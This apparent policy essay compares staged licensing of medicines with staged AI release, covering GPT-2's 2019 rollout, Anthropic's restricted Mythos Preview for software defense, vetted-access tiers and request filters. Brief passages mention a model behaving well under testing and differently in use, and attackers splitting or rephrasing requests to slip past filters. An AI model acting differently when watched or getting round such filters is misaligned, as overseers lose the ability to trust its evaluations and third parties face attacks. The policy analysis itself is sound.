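# Adaptive drug licensing as a template for widening AI deployment in stages

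## Staged licenses for medicines and the proposal to copy them for AI

Adaptive licensing is a planned way of licensing a medicine in steps. The regulator first allows the medicine for a small group of patients, usually people with a serious illness and few other treatments, and widens the license to further groups as evidence comes in. The idea took its present form in the early 2010s and is also called staggered approval, progressive licensing or adaptive pathways. Since 2023, some scientists, policy researchers and officials have proposed that governments approve the most capable AI models in roughly the way they approve drugs. Most of these proposals copy ordinary drug approval, where the regulator makes one main decision before the product goes on sale, rather than adaptive licensing.

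### What a license for a medicine decides

To sell a new medicine, a company needs a marketing authorization, which is legal permission to sell it for stated uses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it. For authorizations that hold across the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) examines the company's file, which contains laboratory studies, clinical trials, manufacturing details, the side effects seen so far and a plan for managing risks. Two members of its expert committee, from different countries, assess the file independently. The whole committee then debates it and votes to recommend approval or refusal. About nine in ten votes are unanimous.

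The stated use, called the indication, is the disease and the group of patients with it for which the company may sell the drug. *Concept of safety of medicines*, by EUPATI, a European academy that trains patients in how drug development works, explains that nobody can judge a drug's safety without first naming the medical problem. Severe nausea is acceptable from a drug that holds back a deadly cancer, but not from one that cures a headache. Regulators therefore weigh a drug's expected benefits against its expected harms in the intended group of patients, a judgment called the benefit–risk balance. They refuse a license if the balance is unfavorable. According to EUPATI's *Marketing authorisation*, they also refuse if the company has not properly shown that the drug works, or if the drug's contents differ from what the company declared. A positive balance applies to the group as a whole,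 so doctor and patient still have to decide whether the drug suits that patient.

Companies can apply for further indications later, and regulators can change or withdraw a license, but the first approval matters most. *Adaptive licensing* (Eichler and colleagues, 2012) described the traditional approach as one of "binary decisions". An experimental therapy officially becomes a fully vetted one on the day it is licensed, although nobody has learned anything new about it that day. Rob Hemmings of the British medicines regulator called this moment the "big bang" in his slides for a talk, *EMA Adaptive licensing*. The drug moves from closely watched trials with a limited number of patients into ordinary practice, where control and monitoring are both much weaker.

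Regulators had a decent reason to put so much weight on one approval decision. According to *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015), they used to have little power over a drug once it was "out the door", so they demanded strong evidence beforehand. Several countries have since given their regulators the power to order further studies and manage risks after a drug goes on sale.

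### Widening a license in steps

Patients were the first to push for more gradual licensing. In the 1980s, HIV activists objected that people were dying while regulators waited for complete evidence. Legislators and agencies responded with accelerated approval in the United States and later with conditional marketing authorization in the European Union. Both let a company sell a drug for a serious disease on less complete data if it supplies the rest afterwards.

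Eichler and colleagues extended the activists' argument to slow diseases. If a steady 1,000 people develop a disease each year, and each has a limited window in which a treatment could still help, then about 1,000 people reach the end of their window every year. A one-year delay therefore means that about 1,000 people miss their chance at treatment, whether the window lasts one year or twenty. This does not hold for a flu pandemic, because cases come in a surge. The calculation also counts only lost chances, and a chance at a drug that does not work is worth nothing. Eichler and colleagues accept this and reject licensing on need alone. They argue that how early patients get a drug should also depend on how likely it is to help them.

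Their answer was the scheme from the 2012 paper, "a prospectively planned, flexible approach to regulation of drugs and biologics" (biologics are medicines made from living cells or organisms). The company and the regulator agree in advance on a series of rounds. In each round, the company gathers evidence, and the regulator evaluates it and adjusts the license to cover more or fewer patients.

An invented drug shows how the rounds work. Suppose a company has a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs.

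1. Among the sickest patients, 30 in 100 die within two years. In a small trial the drug cuts this to 20, and it causes serious liver damage in about 3. Ten deaths averted against three liver injuries is a positive balance, so the regulator licenses the drug for these patients only. For people with early disease, of whom 1 in 100 dies within two years, the same drug could avert at most one death for the same three injuries, and the regulator would refuse. As part of the first license the company commits itself to a trial in moderately ill patients and to a registry that records what happens to everyone who takes the drug.
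2. Two years on, the trial shows that deaths among the moderately ill fall from 10 in 100 to 5. The regulator adds them to the license. Meanwhile the registry has revealed that nearly all the liver damage occurs in carriers of one gene variant. The regulator now requires a genetic test and excludes the carriers, which narrows the license in one direction while it widens in another.
3. With the test in use, liver damage falls to 1 patient in 500. A further trial finds that the drug preserves lung function in early disease. The balance for early patients, negative at the start, has become positive, and the license grows to cover almost everybody with the disease.

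The regulator applied the same standard at all three points. The group under consideration changed, and so did the knowledge about the drug.

Something close to this has happened with real medicines. In 2015 the EU license for Soliris, a drug for a rare blood disease, covered only patients who had already needed transfusions. Regulators extended it to patients who had not, based on registry data, as EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop* records. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, acts on a protein with more than 1,900 known mutated forms. Eichler and colleagues treat it as a model for the future because only a few of the mutations are common enough for a randomized trial, and evidence for the others has to be gathered piecemeal.

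Eichler and colleagues distinguish between risk and uncertainty in early licensing. Under any scheme, they write, the expected benefits must outweigh the expected risks for the group in question. With an early license, however, the regulator could be less certain of this at first, accepting a "balance of probabilities with continuous monitoring" for a while instead of "clear and convincing" evidence. They expect fewer patients to be harmed in total, because fewer people would take the drug while little is known about it and because monitoring would catch problems sooner. It took around 10,000 cases of malformed limbs before doctors made the connection with thalidomide around 1960, whereas three cases of a rare brain infection were enough to raise the alarm about natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, in 2005. Eichler and colleagues concede that these examples are anecdotes and that monitoring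 is still poor at detecting a small increase in a common problem, such as heart attacks among diabetics. The overall gain in safety was their prediction, and several of them worked for drug companies.

The European version created no new kind of license, a point EMA repeated often, probably because many people believed otherwise. *The Iterative Development of Medicines* (Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agency changed the name from adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways to move attention away from earlier authorization and toward the way companies develop medicines. A company used the existing legal routes and still had to show a positive benefit–risk balance for the first group of patients before selling the medicine. It could begin with a small group and widen the indication, obtain a conditional authorization on early data and confirm the benefit afterwards,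 or combine the two strategies. Only the first strategy widens access in stages. At the EMA workshop, participants asked why anybody needed the concept if the rules stayed the same. Tomas Salmonson, who chaired the agency's expert committee, answered that many companies had asked for a conditional authorization late, once it was clear that they would not get a standard one. The adaptive approach would have them plan for it from the start.

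EMA piloted the idea between March 2014 and August 2016. It invited companies to discuss drugs already under development, informally and without commitment, with regulators, patients and the bodies that advise health systems on which medicines to pay for. EMA's *Adaptive pathways* reports 62 applications, of which the agency chose 18 for face-to-face meetings. By the end, six had gone on to formal joint advice from EMA and the health-system advisers, and one to ordinary scientific advice from EMA alone. The agency judged most of the proposals unsuitable and, according to its press release at the close of the pilot, told those companies to take the traditional route. It then folded the approach into its existing advice procedure. Because the pilot produced advice on development plans, it doesn't show whether patients do better under staged licenses. It does suggest that few medicines suit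 such licenses, even among those that companies volunteered. After the closing workshop, critics still had questions, including whether doctors would prescribe a restricted medicine only to the restricted group.

### From drugs to AI models

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the models on text, images and other data. The most capable ones, often called frontier models, can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for a user. Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let people send requests through a chatbot or through an interface for other programs (an API), which lets the developer see the requests, refuse some and close accounts. Or they can publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable computers can then run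 or alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

A deployment permission is a decision about who may use a model, for what, and under which safeguards. A regulator could make that decision, but developers have made it alone for most models so far. The rough counterpart of a drug's indication would be a set of users and a set of uses, such as security engineers looking for flaws in their own company's software.

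Calls for a regulator to make the decision multiplied in 2023. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes "a growing chorus" for scrutiny of AI before it reaches the market. On May 16, 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Marcus wanted a federal agency that could review AI systems before release, check how they performed in use and recall faulty ones. When a senator pressed him for details, he asked for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). He also told the senators, in remarks published by TIME as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, that nobody yet knew whether the benefits of AI would outweigh its risks. Drug regulators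 also weigh benefits against risks, but they do so for one product in one group of patients rather than for a whole technology.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployment license for AI as a policy option, with drug regulation as the analogy. A developer would need government permission "to widely deploy" a new frontier model, and would have to meet a set of safety standards to get and keep that permission. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities and might be too heavy for the models of 2023. They also doubted that a deployment license would be enough, because someone could steal a model before release, and developers often use a model internally or with small groups of testers first. They therefore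 raised the possibility of a second license for development.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed plan. It describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador based the proposed procedure for AI mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer would need authorization before training a model that used more than some large amount of computation. During training, the developer and regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment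 card" listing the conditions of legal use and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an executive order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) connects the plan with fears about cyberattacks and with Anthropic's model Mythos. An order followed in June, and some models have since been released to limited groups first, with government approval. Hassett's wording does not fit drugs very well, because the FDA and its counterparts license many dangerous medicines for patients whose disease is worse than the drug's risks.

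These proposals differ considerably in detail, but each has one main approval that determines whether the public gets the model. Salvador's plan has several stages, but they cover the model's development. Anderljung and colleagues come closest to a license that adapts. They want the assessed risk to determine the form of release, from no release to unrestricted release, and they want developers to repeat the assessment and update the safeguards when new information turns up. Even so, they do not propose releasing the model to one group of users first and using that group's experience to decide whether a second group gets it. Their license covers wide deployment, so developers decide on smaller releases themselves unless a development license covers those too. Drug law is stricter on this point, because in the United States a company needs the FDA's clearance even to begin trials on people.

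### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

The most careful examination of the analogy is *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard historian of the FDA. It describes the FDA model as approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. These two powers support each other. The regulator's standard is usually higher than the firm's own, so the firm does more testing than it otherwise would. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it will soon submit another application and has good reason to maintain good relations with the regulator.

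In their account, this works for medicines because of conditions that took most of a century to build. The regulated product is a molecule, and everyone can tell whether two batches contain the same one. The firms are known, and there are not too many of them. Toxicologists know most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Trials are hard to hide, and so are sales of unapproved drugs, partly because insurers will not pay for them.

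Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. A customer can change what a model can do by retraining it or connecting it to other software, which makes it hard to say when it has become a new product or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may have less expertise and less access to the model's inner workings. A failed drug does no harm sitting on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it.

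Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper difficulty in testing. Nobody can assign a probability to some AI harms, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, tends to cover scenarios people have already imagined. They compare it to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave well when tested and differently in use. They also worry about enforcement. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce oversaw AI developers. A developer could also move to a country with laxer rules, although training requires so much computing power that secret projects may be easier to detect.

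The two obstacles they rank highest are enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Without such indicators, AI testing looks little like the "large samples and well-defined risks" of drug approval. They don't call FDA-style approval for AI impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, and regulators could block most drugs before sale only from the 1930s. They would copy this gradual approach from the FDA. Governments could start with registration, reporting duties and a system for collecting data on incidents, fund better tests, and see whether a common way of measuring the risks emerges. They acknowledge that if the worst harms come early, there may be no later chance to apply what was learned.

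Carpenter and Ezell considered a single approval. Their objection from uncertainty is somewhat weaker against a license that widens in steps, since adaptive licensing exists for products that regulators do not yet fully understand and it limits how many people depend on the first guess. The objection remains as strong where a single user could do catastrophic damage, because starting with a small group then limits the harm much less than it does with a drug. Their objections about scope and enforcement become more serious. A regulator who approves a model once has to identify it once and enforce one prohibition, whereas widening access in stages requires the regulator to track throughout which version people are using, who they are and what they do with it, while keeping everyone else out.

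The comparison between medicines and AI is easier to judge in parts. Someone has to choose the first users and uses, and someone has to control access after the license is granted. The limited release has to produce evidence that is relevant to the next group, and a person or body with authority has to decide when that evidence is enough. Software adds a further problem because the product changes while it is licensed and, if its weights are downloadable, can spread until no one is able to recall it. The license holder also owes studies and safeguards after the license is granted, and someone needs the power to revoke it.

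## Choosing the first users and uses

### The first patients

Staged licenses usually start with severely ill patients who have no good treatment. They have less to lose if an unproven drug turns out to be useless, because they didn't give up an effective treatment to try it. Uguen, Lönngren and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerating development, registration and access to medicines for rare diseases*, expect people with very rare and very serious diseases to be more willing than others to accept the risks of a drug still under evaluation. At the time, fewer than 2% of known rare diseases had an approved treatment. Their paper came out of a meeting supported by the drug company GSK, though the speakers included the head of a European patients' organization.

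Regulators also look for the patients in whom the drug is most likely to work. According to the EMA, the first authorization should cover a small population that is likely to benefit most. A laboratory test can sometimes identify these patients. For example, the cancer drug cetuximab works against certain tumors if the KRAS gene is normal, but does little or nothing if it has mutated.

Suppose a drug helps 60 in 100 patients whose tumors carry a certain marker, helps nobody else, and causes a serious side effect in 20 in 100 of all who take it. If a quarter of all patients have the marker, then among 100 unselected patients the drug would help 15 and harm 20. Assuming that a benefit and a side effect weigh about the same, the regulator could license the drug for patients with the marker but would have to refuse a license covering all patients.

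How much uncertainty is acceptable differs from one group to the next. Eichler and colleagues want it to depend on the burden of the disease, how much the drug might help and, where possible, what the patients prefer. They report that patient representatives do not always push for the earliest access. They also suggest starting with diseases that only a few specialist centers treat, because those centers can more easily limit a drug to its intended patients.

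The bodies that pay for medicines have been less enthusiastic. *Payers' Views of the Changes* points out that "unmet medical need" has no precise definition, although the whole selection depends on it. It also makes the more basic objection that even seriously ill people should receive a poorly understood medicine only in clinical trials, not in everyday care, since it might harm them without helping. Most companies in EMA's pilot planned to begin narrowly. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, counted 15 of 19 accepted proposals that aimed to widen the indication later. One company wanted to test a cell therapy in a subgroup of people with dangerously poor blood flow to the legs before trying it in others.

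### Five ways to narrow an AI permission

A drug license is restricted mainly by indication. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can set limits for each account and request, so permission for the model can be restricted by user, use, ability, degree of autonomy and volume.

Limits on users often come with limits on uses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets verified security professionals do work that the company's filters would otherwise block. Approval covers work on an organization's own code and systems. An organization that wants to do the same work for customers has to apply again for each service it offers.

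A developer can also switch off some of a model's abilities and give the rest to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable class of models, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when a user asks Fable 5 for certain risky help with cybersecurity or biology, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers. OpenAI, by contrast, gave security researchers it had vetted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

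A product can restrict what users do with a model as well as how much the model does before a person steps in. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with the restricted model Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They cannot give Mythos 5 instructions. It searches the code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and a person has to approve each repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a finished repair has much less opportunity to steer the model toward an attack than someone with direct access. The closest medical equivalent is probably a drug that only hospital staff may administer.

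The two fields look alike only in limiting the volume of use. Slides from the European Medicines Agency show the number of treated patients growing more slowly after a first adaptive license than after an ordinary one, because of the restrictions. Anthropic's program, set up in October 2026, caps the number of people per organization in its more dangerous tiers. This limits use only loosely, because one person can run a model on many tasks at once.

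| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, including writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

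### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, which was new. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced on February 14 that OpenAI would hold back the full model and publish a much smaller one. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails. It knew that some researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

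The company then published four versions for anyone to download over nine months, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI gave selected partners the larger versions before their public release so that they could study them. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) presents the gaps between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

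OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner, a center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

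Meanwhile, the reason for waiting weakened. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute that also staged a release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

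OpenAI first released a weaker version of GPT-2 to everybody, which is nearly the reverse of adaptive licensing, where a regulator first allows a few people to use the same drug that others may get later. This had one advantage as a test, because the first users included anyone who might want to abuse the model. But the absence of misuse of a weak model is little evidence about a stronger one, so that evidence had to come from the partners' work on the full version. OpenAI also could not have reversed any of the steps, since people kept their copies.

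### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the company would not make the model generally available. Instead, Anthropic provided it for defensive work to eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free usage.

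The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and join these into complete attacks.

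Anthropic put defenders first because the same skills can be used to repair software, and a repair in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which tested the model separately, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

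Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. These figures are more informative because outsiders did most of the checking.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organizations whose code could be exploited in a catastrophic attack. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after the announcement, the Claude Security scans followed in August, and by October individual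 researchers could apply for the lowest tier of restricted access.

### Danger to people outside the first group

In adaptive licensing, the first patients bear the risk and also hope to benefit, which is a large part of why a regulator may let them accept more uncertainty than others. With Mythos Preview, most of the risk falls on third parties. A bank that uses the model can accept a risk to its own systems, but it can't accept one on behalf of a hospital that someone might attack with the same model. The bank's need for better security, however urgent, is therefore not enough to justify access, as a dying patient's need for a drug might be.

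Anthropic instead chose partners who are unlikely to attack anyone and whose repairs help many people who never use the model. This is sensible, but it makes the first group a poor test of how the public would behave. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 members of the public would attack somebody with the model, and that vetting keeps all of them out. The vetted users would then carry out no attacks whether the safeguards were excellent or absent, so a clean record would not help distinguish the two cases. Drug regulators have an easier time. Liver damage among the sickest patients at least warns them about liver damage in others, because nobody chose the first patients for their healthy livers.

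Vetted users may also have a version with fewer safeguards, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their experience then shows how often the model's findings are correct and how it behaves for people who mean well, but it does not test the filters on which a public release would depend. A restricted release can also reveal whether outsiders get in. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's summary from late April, mentions reported unauthorized access during the model's restricted release, involving a third-party vendor that Anthropic had not named. The public did not yet know whether anything had leaked as a result.

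Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for a model like Mythos. Together with the restricted release, this plan combines the two designs by giving a strong model to a few trusted users and a weaker one to the public, which includes untrustworthy people. The combination gives better evidence than either design alone. Somebody still has to check that filters that stop attacks on the weaker model also stop them on the stronger one, where a successful attacker gains more.

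### The head start

A good reply to the complaint about evidence is that the first stage was never meant as a trial. Anthropic's stated purpose was to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, the release succeeds to the extent that defenders repair dangerous flaws in time, and nobody needs to draw conclusions about the public from the partners' good behavior.

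The early results by this measure were mixed. Open-source projects had repaired 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May 22. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list the count for all severities, which was 97 repaired out of 1,596 reported. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw had only begun. It was also probably missing some repairs that projects had made without announcing them. But it acknowledged a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

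Companies repairing their own code were much faster. They fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security and Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. A head start therefore seems to help most when an organization has the staff to use it. A repair protects users only once they install it, and until then attackers can target a known flaw.

How long a permission based on a head start can last also depends largely on competitors. In May 2019, OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2 partly because many others could train something similar. A rival's freely available model can leave little reason to withhold a comparable one. This differs from medicines, where a rival's drug does not make the first company's drug any safer for a wider group of patients.

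### Unequal access

The first recipients of Mythos Preview were mostly large companies, some of which sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) called them a "handpicked group" and reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release. Over the next two months, organizations lobbied Anthropic for access. A security company without access has to compete against rivals that can find flaws it cannot. The AI developers who decide on access also earn money from the organizations they admit. According to Fortune (2026), some security experts and open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use the model.

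The usual defense is that software from the largest companies runs nearly everywhere, so their repairs reach the most people. This is persuasive about repairs, but it doesn't address smaller competitors or organizations that depend on unusual software no partner maintains. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations in April and added a fund of $35 million in usage credits in August. Anthropic itself considers the group with access much too small, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But opening the model to all of them at once would be nearly the same as a public release, and attackers would get it too. Products such as Claude Security partly solve this by spreading the repairs without giving more people direct access to the model.

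A further improvement, taken from medicine, would be to set criteria for access instead of choosing users individually. A drug is licensed for a diagnosis, and anyone with that diagnosis qualifies, though price and distance keep some people out in practice. Anthropic began with a list of chosen organizations and moved closer to the medical approach in October, when it published requirements for each tier and let anyone who met them apply.

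The company still makes the decisions, with the US government taking part in the reviews for the highest tier. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposes letting a neutral "staged release board" choose early users. The board was meant mainly to widen the range of people who examine a model, and to protect those who publish unflattering results from losing their access. It could also remove commercial interest from the selection. Its members would still have to rank the applicants, though, and a small hospital's security team might wait as long as it would if the company chose.

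## Who controls access once a product is licensed

A narrow first license protects people only if the product stays with the patients or users it covers. Drug regulators have no staff in doctors' offices or pharmacies, so they rely on others to turn away patients outside the license. Those people were doing this long before anyone proposed licensing in stages.

### Prescribers, pharmacists and payers

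Patients can't get a prescription drug on their own. A doctor, or another clinician authorized to prescribe, first examines and diagnoses them. Patients may describe their symptoms badly or be set on a particular drug, but the clinician can order a scan or a blood test, and risks losing the right to practice by prescribing carelessly. A pharmacist then checks the prescription for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, and can call the prescriber or refuse to fill it. Finally, an insurer or public health service decides whether to pay. For an expensive drug, it may first require proof of the diagnosis, such as a lab report showing that a tumor has the right mutation.

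This works fairly well because the people involved have different information and different employers, so a patient who misleads the doctor may still fail to convince the insurer.

In the United States, a drug's license limits what the company may advertise, but it doesn't bind doctors, who may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes if they think it medically justified. This is called off-label use. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 drugs in 2001 was off-label. Nearly three-quarters of that off-label use had little or no scientific support.

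Off-label prescribing is often reasonable, for example for children, whom many trials leave out. It is a bigger problem for a staged license than for an ordinary one, because the patients outside a first license usually far outnumber those inside. Suppose a license covers 10,000 severely ill people, and another 200,000 have a milder form of the disease. If doctors prescribe the drug to 5% of the milder cases, 10,000 people take it outside the license, as many as the license covers. Payers are probably the best defense against this, at least for expensive drugs, since they have less reason to object to cheap ones.

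### A user who states the purpose

A general-purpose AI model has no comparable chain. A security tester with a contract and a criminal can send a model the same request to look for a way past a website's login page. The developer has the text, an account and perhaps some payment details, but can't examine the website's owner as a doctor examines a patient. Users in effect write their own prescriptions. No payer asks about the purpose either, because one subscription covers every use.

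The AI counterpart of off-label use is using a model for a purpose outside the deployment permission, such as attacking a stranger's network with access granted for testing one's own. This is much harder to measure than off-label prescribing because there is no independent record of what a request to a model is for, whereas Radley and colleagues could compare each drug with the diagnosis a doctor had recorded.

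Developers and others have built several partial substitutes for the medical chain. The closest to a prescriber's judgment is a trusted-access program, in which a company checks users before giving them access to AI capabilities that the public cannot use.

### Identity and purpose checks at OpenAI

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It then added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By November, OpenAI had renamed the program Daybreak Access and divided it into two levels, Blue and Red.

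Individuals need a paid plan, stronger account protection and a physical security key for signing in. They also have to prove their identity with a government ID and the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks perform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organizations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI asks them to describe their intended use and attest to their answers.

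Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while the more capable Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Red approval, which is separate, also reduces refusals on Astra and makes an organization eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized security model. To use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, an organization needs another approval and must connect from approved network addresses.

These checks are better at establishing who users are than what they are doing. Users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but the published rules mostly rely on users to say whether they have that permission. The identity check should still deter some abuse, since OpenAI can link an account to a real person and withdraw access. The security key makes a stolen password harder to use, but neither measure does much to stop a verified professional who decides to attack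 someone.

Vetting can also exclude the wrong people. After discovering a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The program is also unavailable in some regions. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects can try another developer, but that developer may not offer a comparable model, whereas a patient who disagrees with a doctor can usually see another one.

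### Businesses and cloud providers

Many people use a model through another organization's product, and that organization may know its users far better than the developer does. A hospital knows which of its users are nurses, and a bank knows who owns an account. In Daybreak, administrators at an approved organization choose which employees and projects get access, so OpenAI relies partly on their judgment.

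A business that controls access to an AI model has a conflict of interest, because it earns money by admitting customers. A pharmacist also sells a product, but has professional training and answers to a licensing board. A business that offers an AI model is often bound mainly by its contract with the developer. Responsibility can also be hard to trace when several companies are involved. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes medical products in which one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it and others supply plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability.

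Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and often offer other companies' models, are one step further from the user. They can check who pays, restrict certain countries, notice unusually heavy use and close an account. They usually know little about the purpose of the work, and business customers prefer it that way. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service but still approves each customer itself, so Amazon acts more like a wholesaler than a pharmacist. An approved customer could still pass its access on to someone else. Neither cloud providers nor other gatekeepers have much control over a model that can be downloaded.

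### Automated refusal

Of these checks, only filters can run on every request. OpenAI's systems can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and the model may also decline to help. Even approved Daybreak users can be refused if a request looks like it has an offensive purpose or is too ambiguous.

Filtering requests is difficult because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. If 1,000 of a million security-related requests were malicious, a filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest would stop 950 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. More than nineteen in twenty blocked requests would be legitimate. Making the filter stricter would stop a few more attacks but anger many more defenders, and loosening it would do the opposite.

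Trusted access can't establish users' purposes very well, but it reduces the number of legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked, which I think is a better argument for it. If vetted users make 90% of the legitimate requests and are exempt from the filter, wrongly blocked requests fall from about 20,000 to 2,000. The filter still catches 950 malicious requests, provided that no attackers passed the vetting.

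Attackers can also rephrase a request or divide a job into steps that look harmless one at a time. Patients try something similar when they visit several doctors for the same drug, but pharmacy records can expose them. A developer can look for patterns across one account's requests, but will have more trouble if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models.

### Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview

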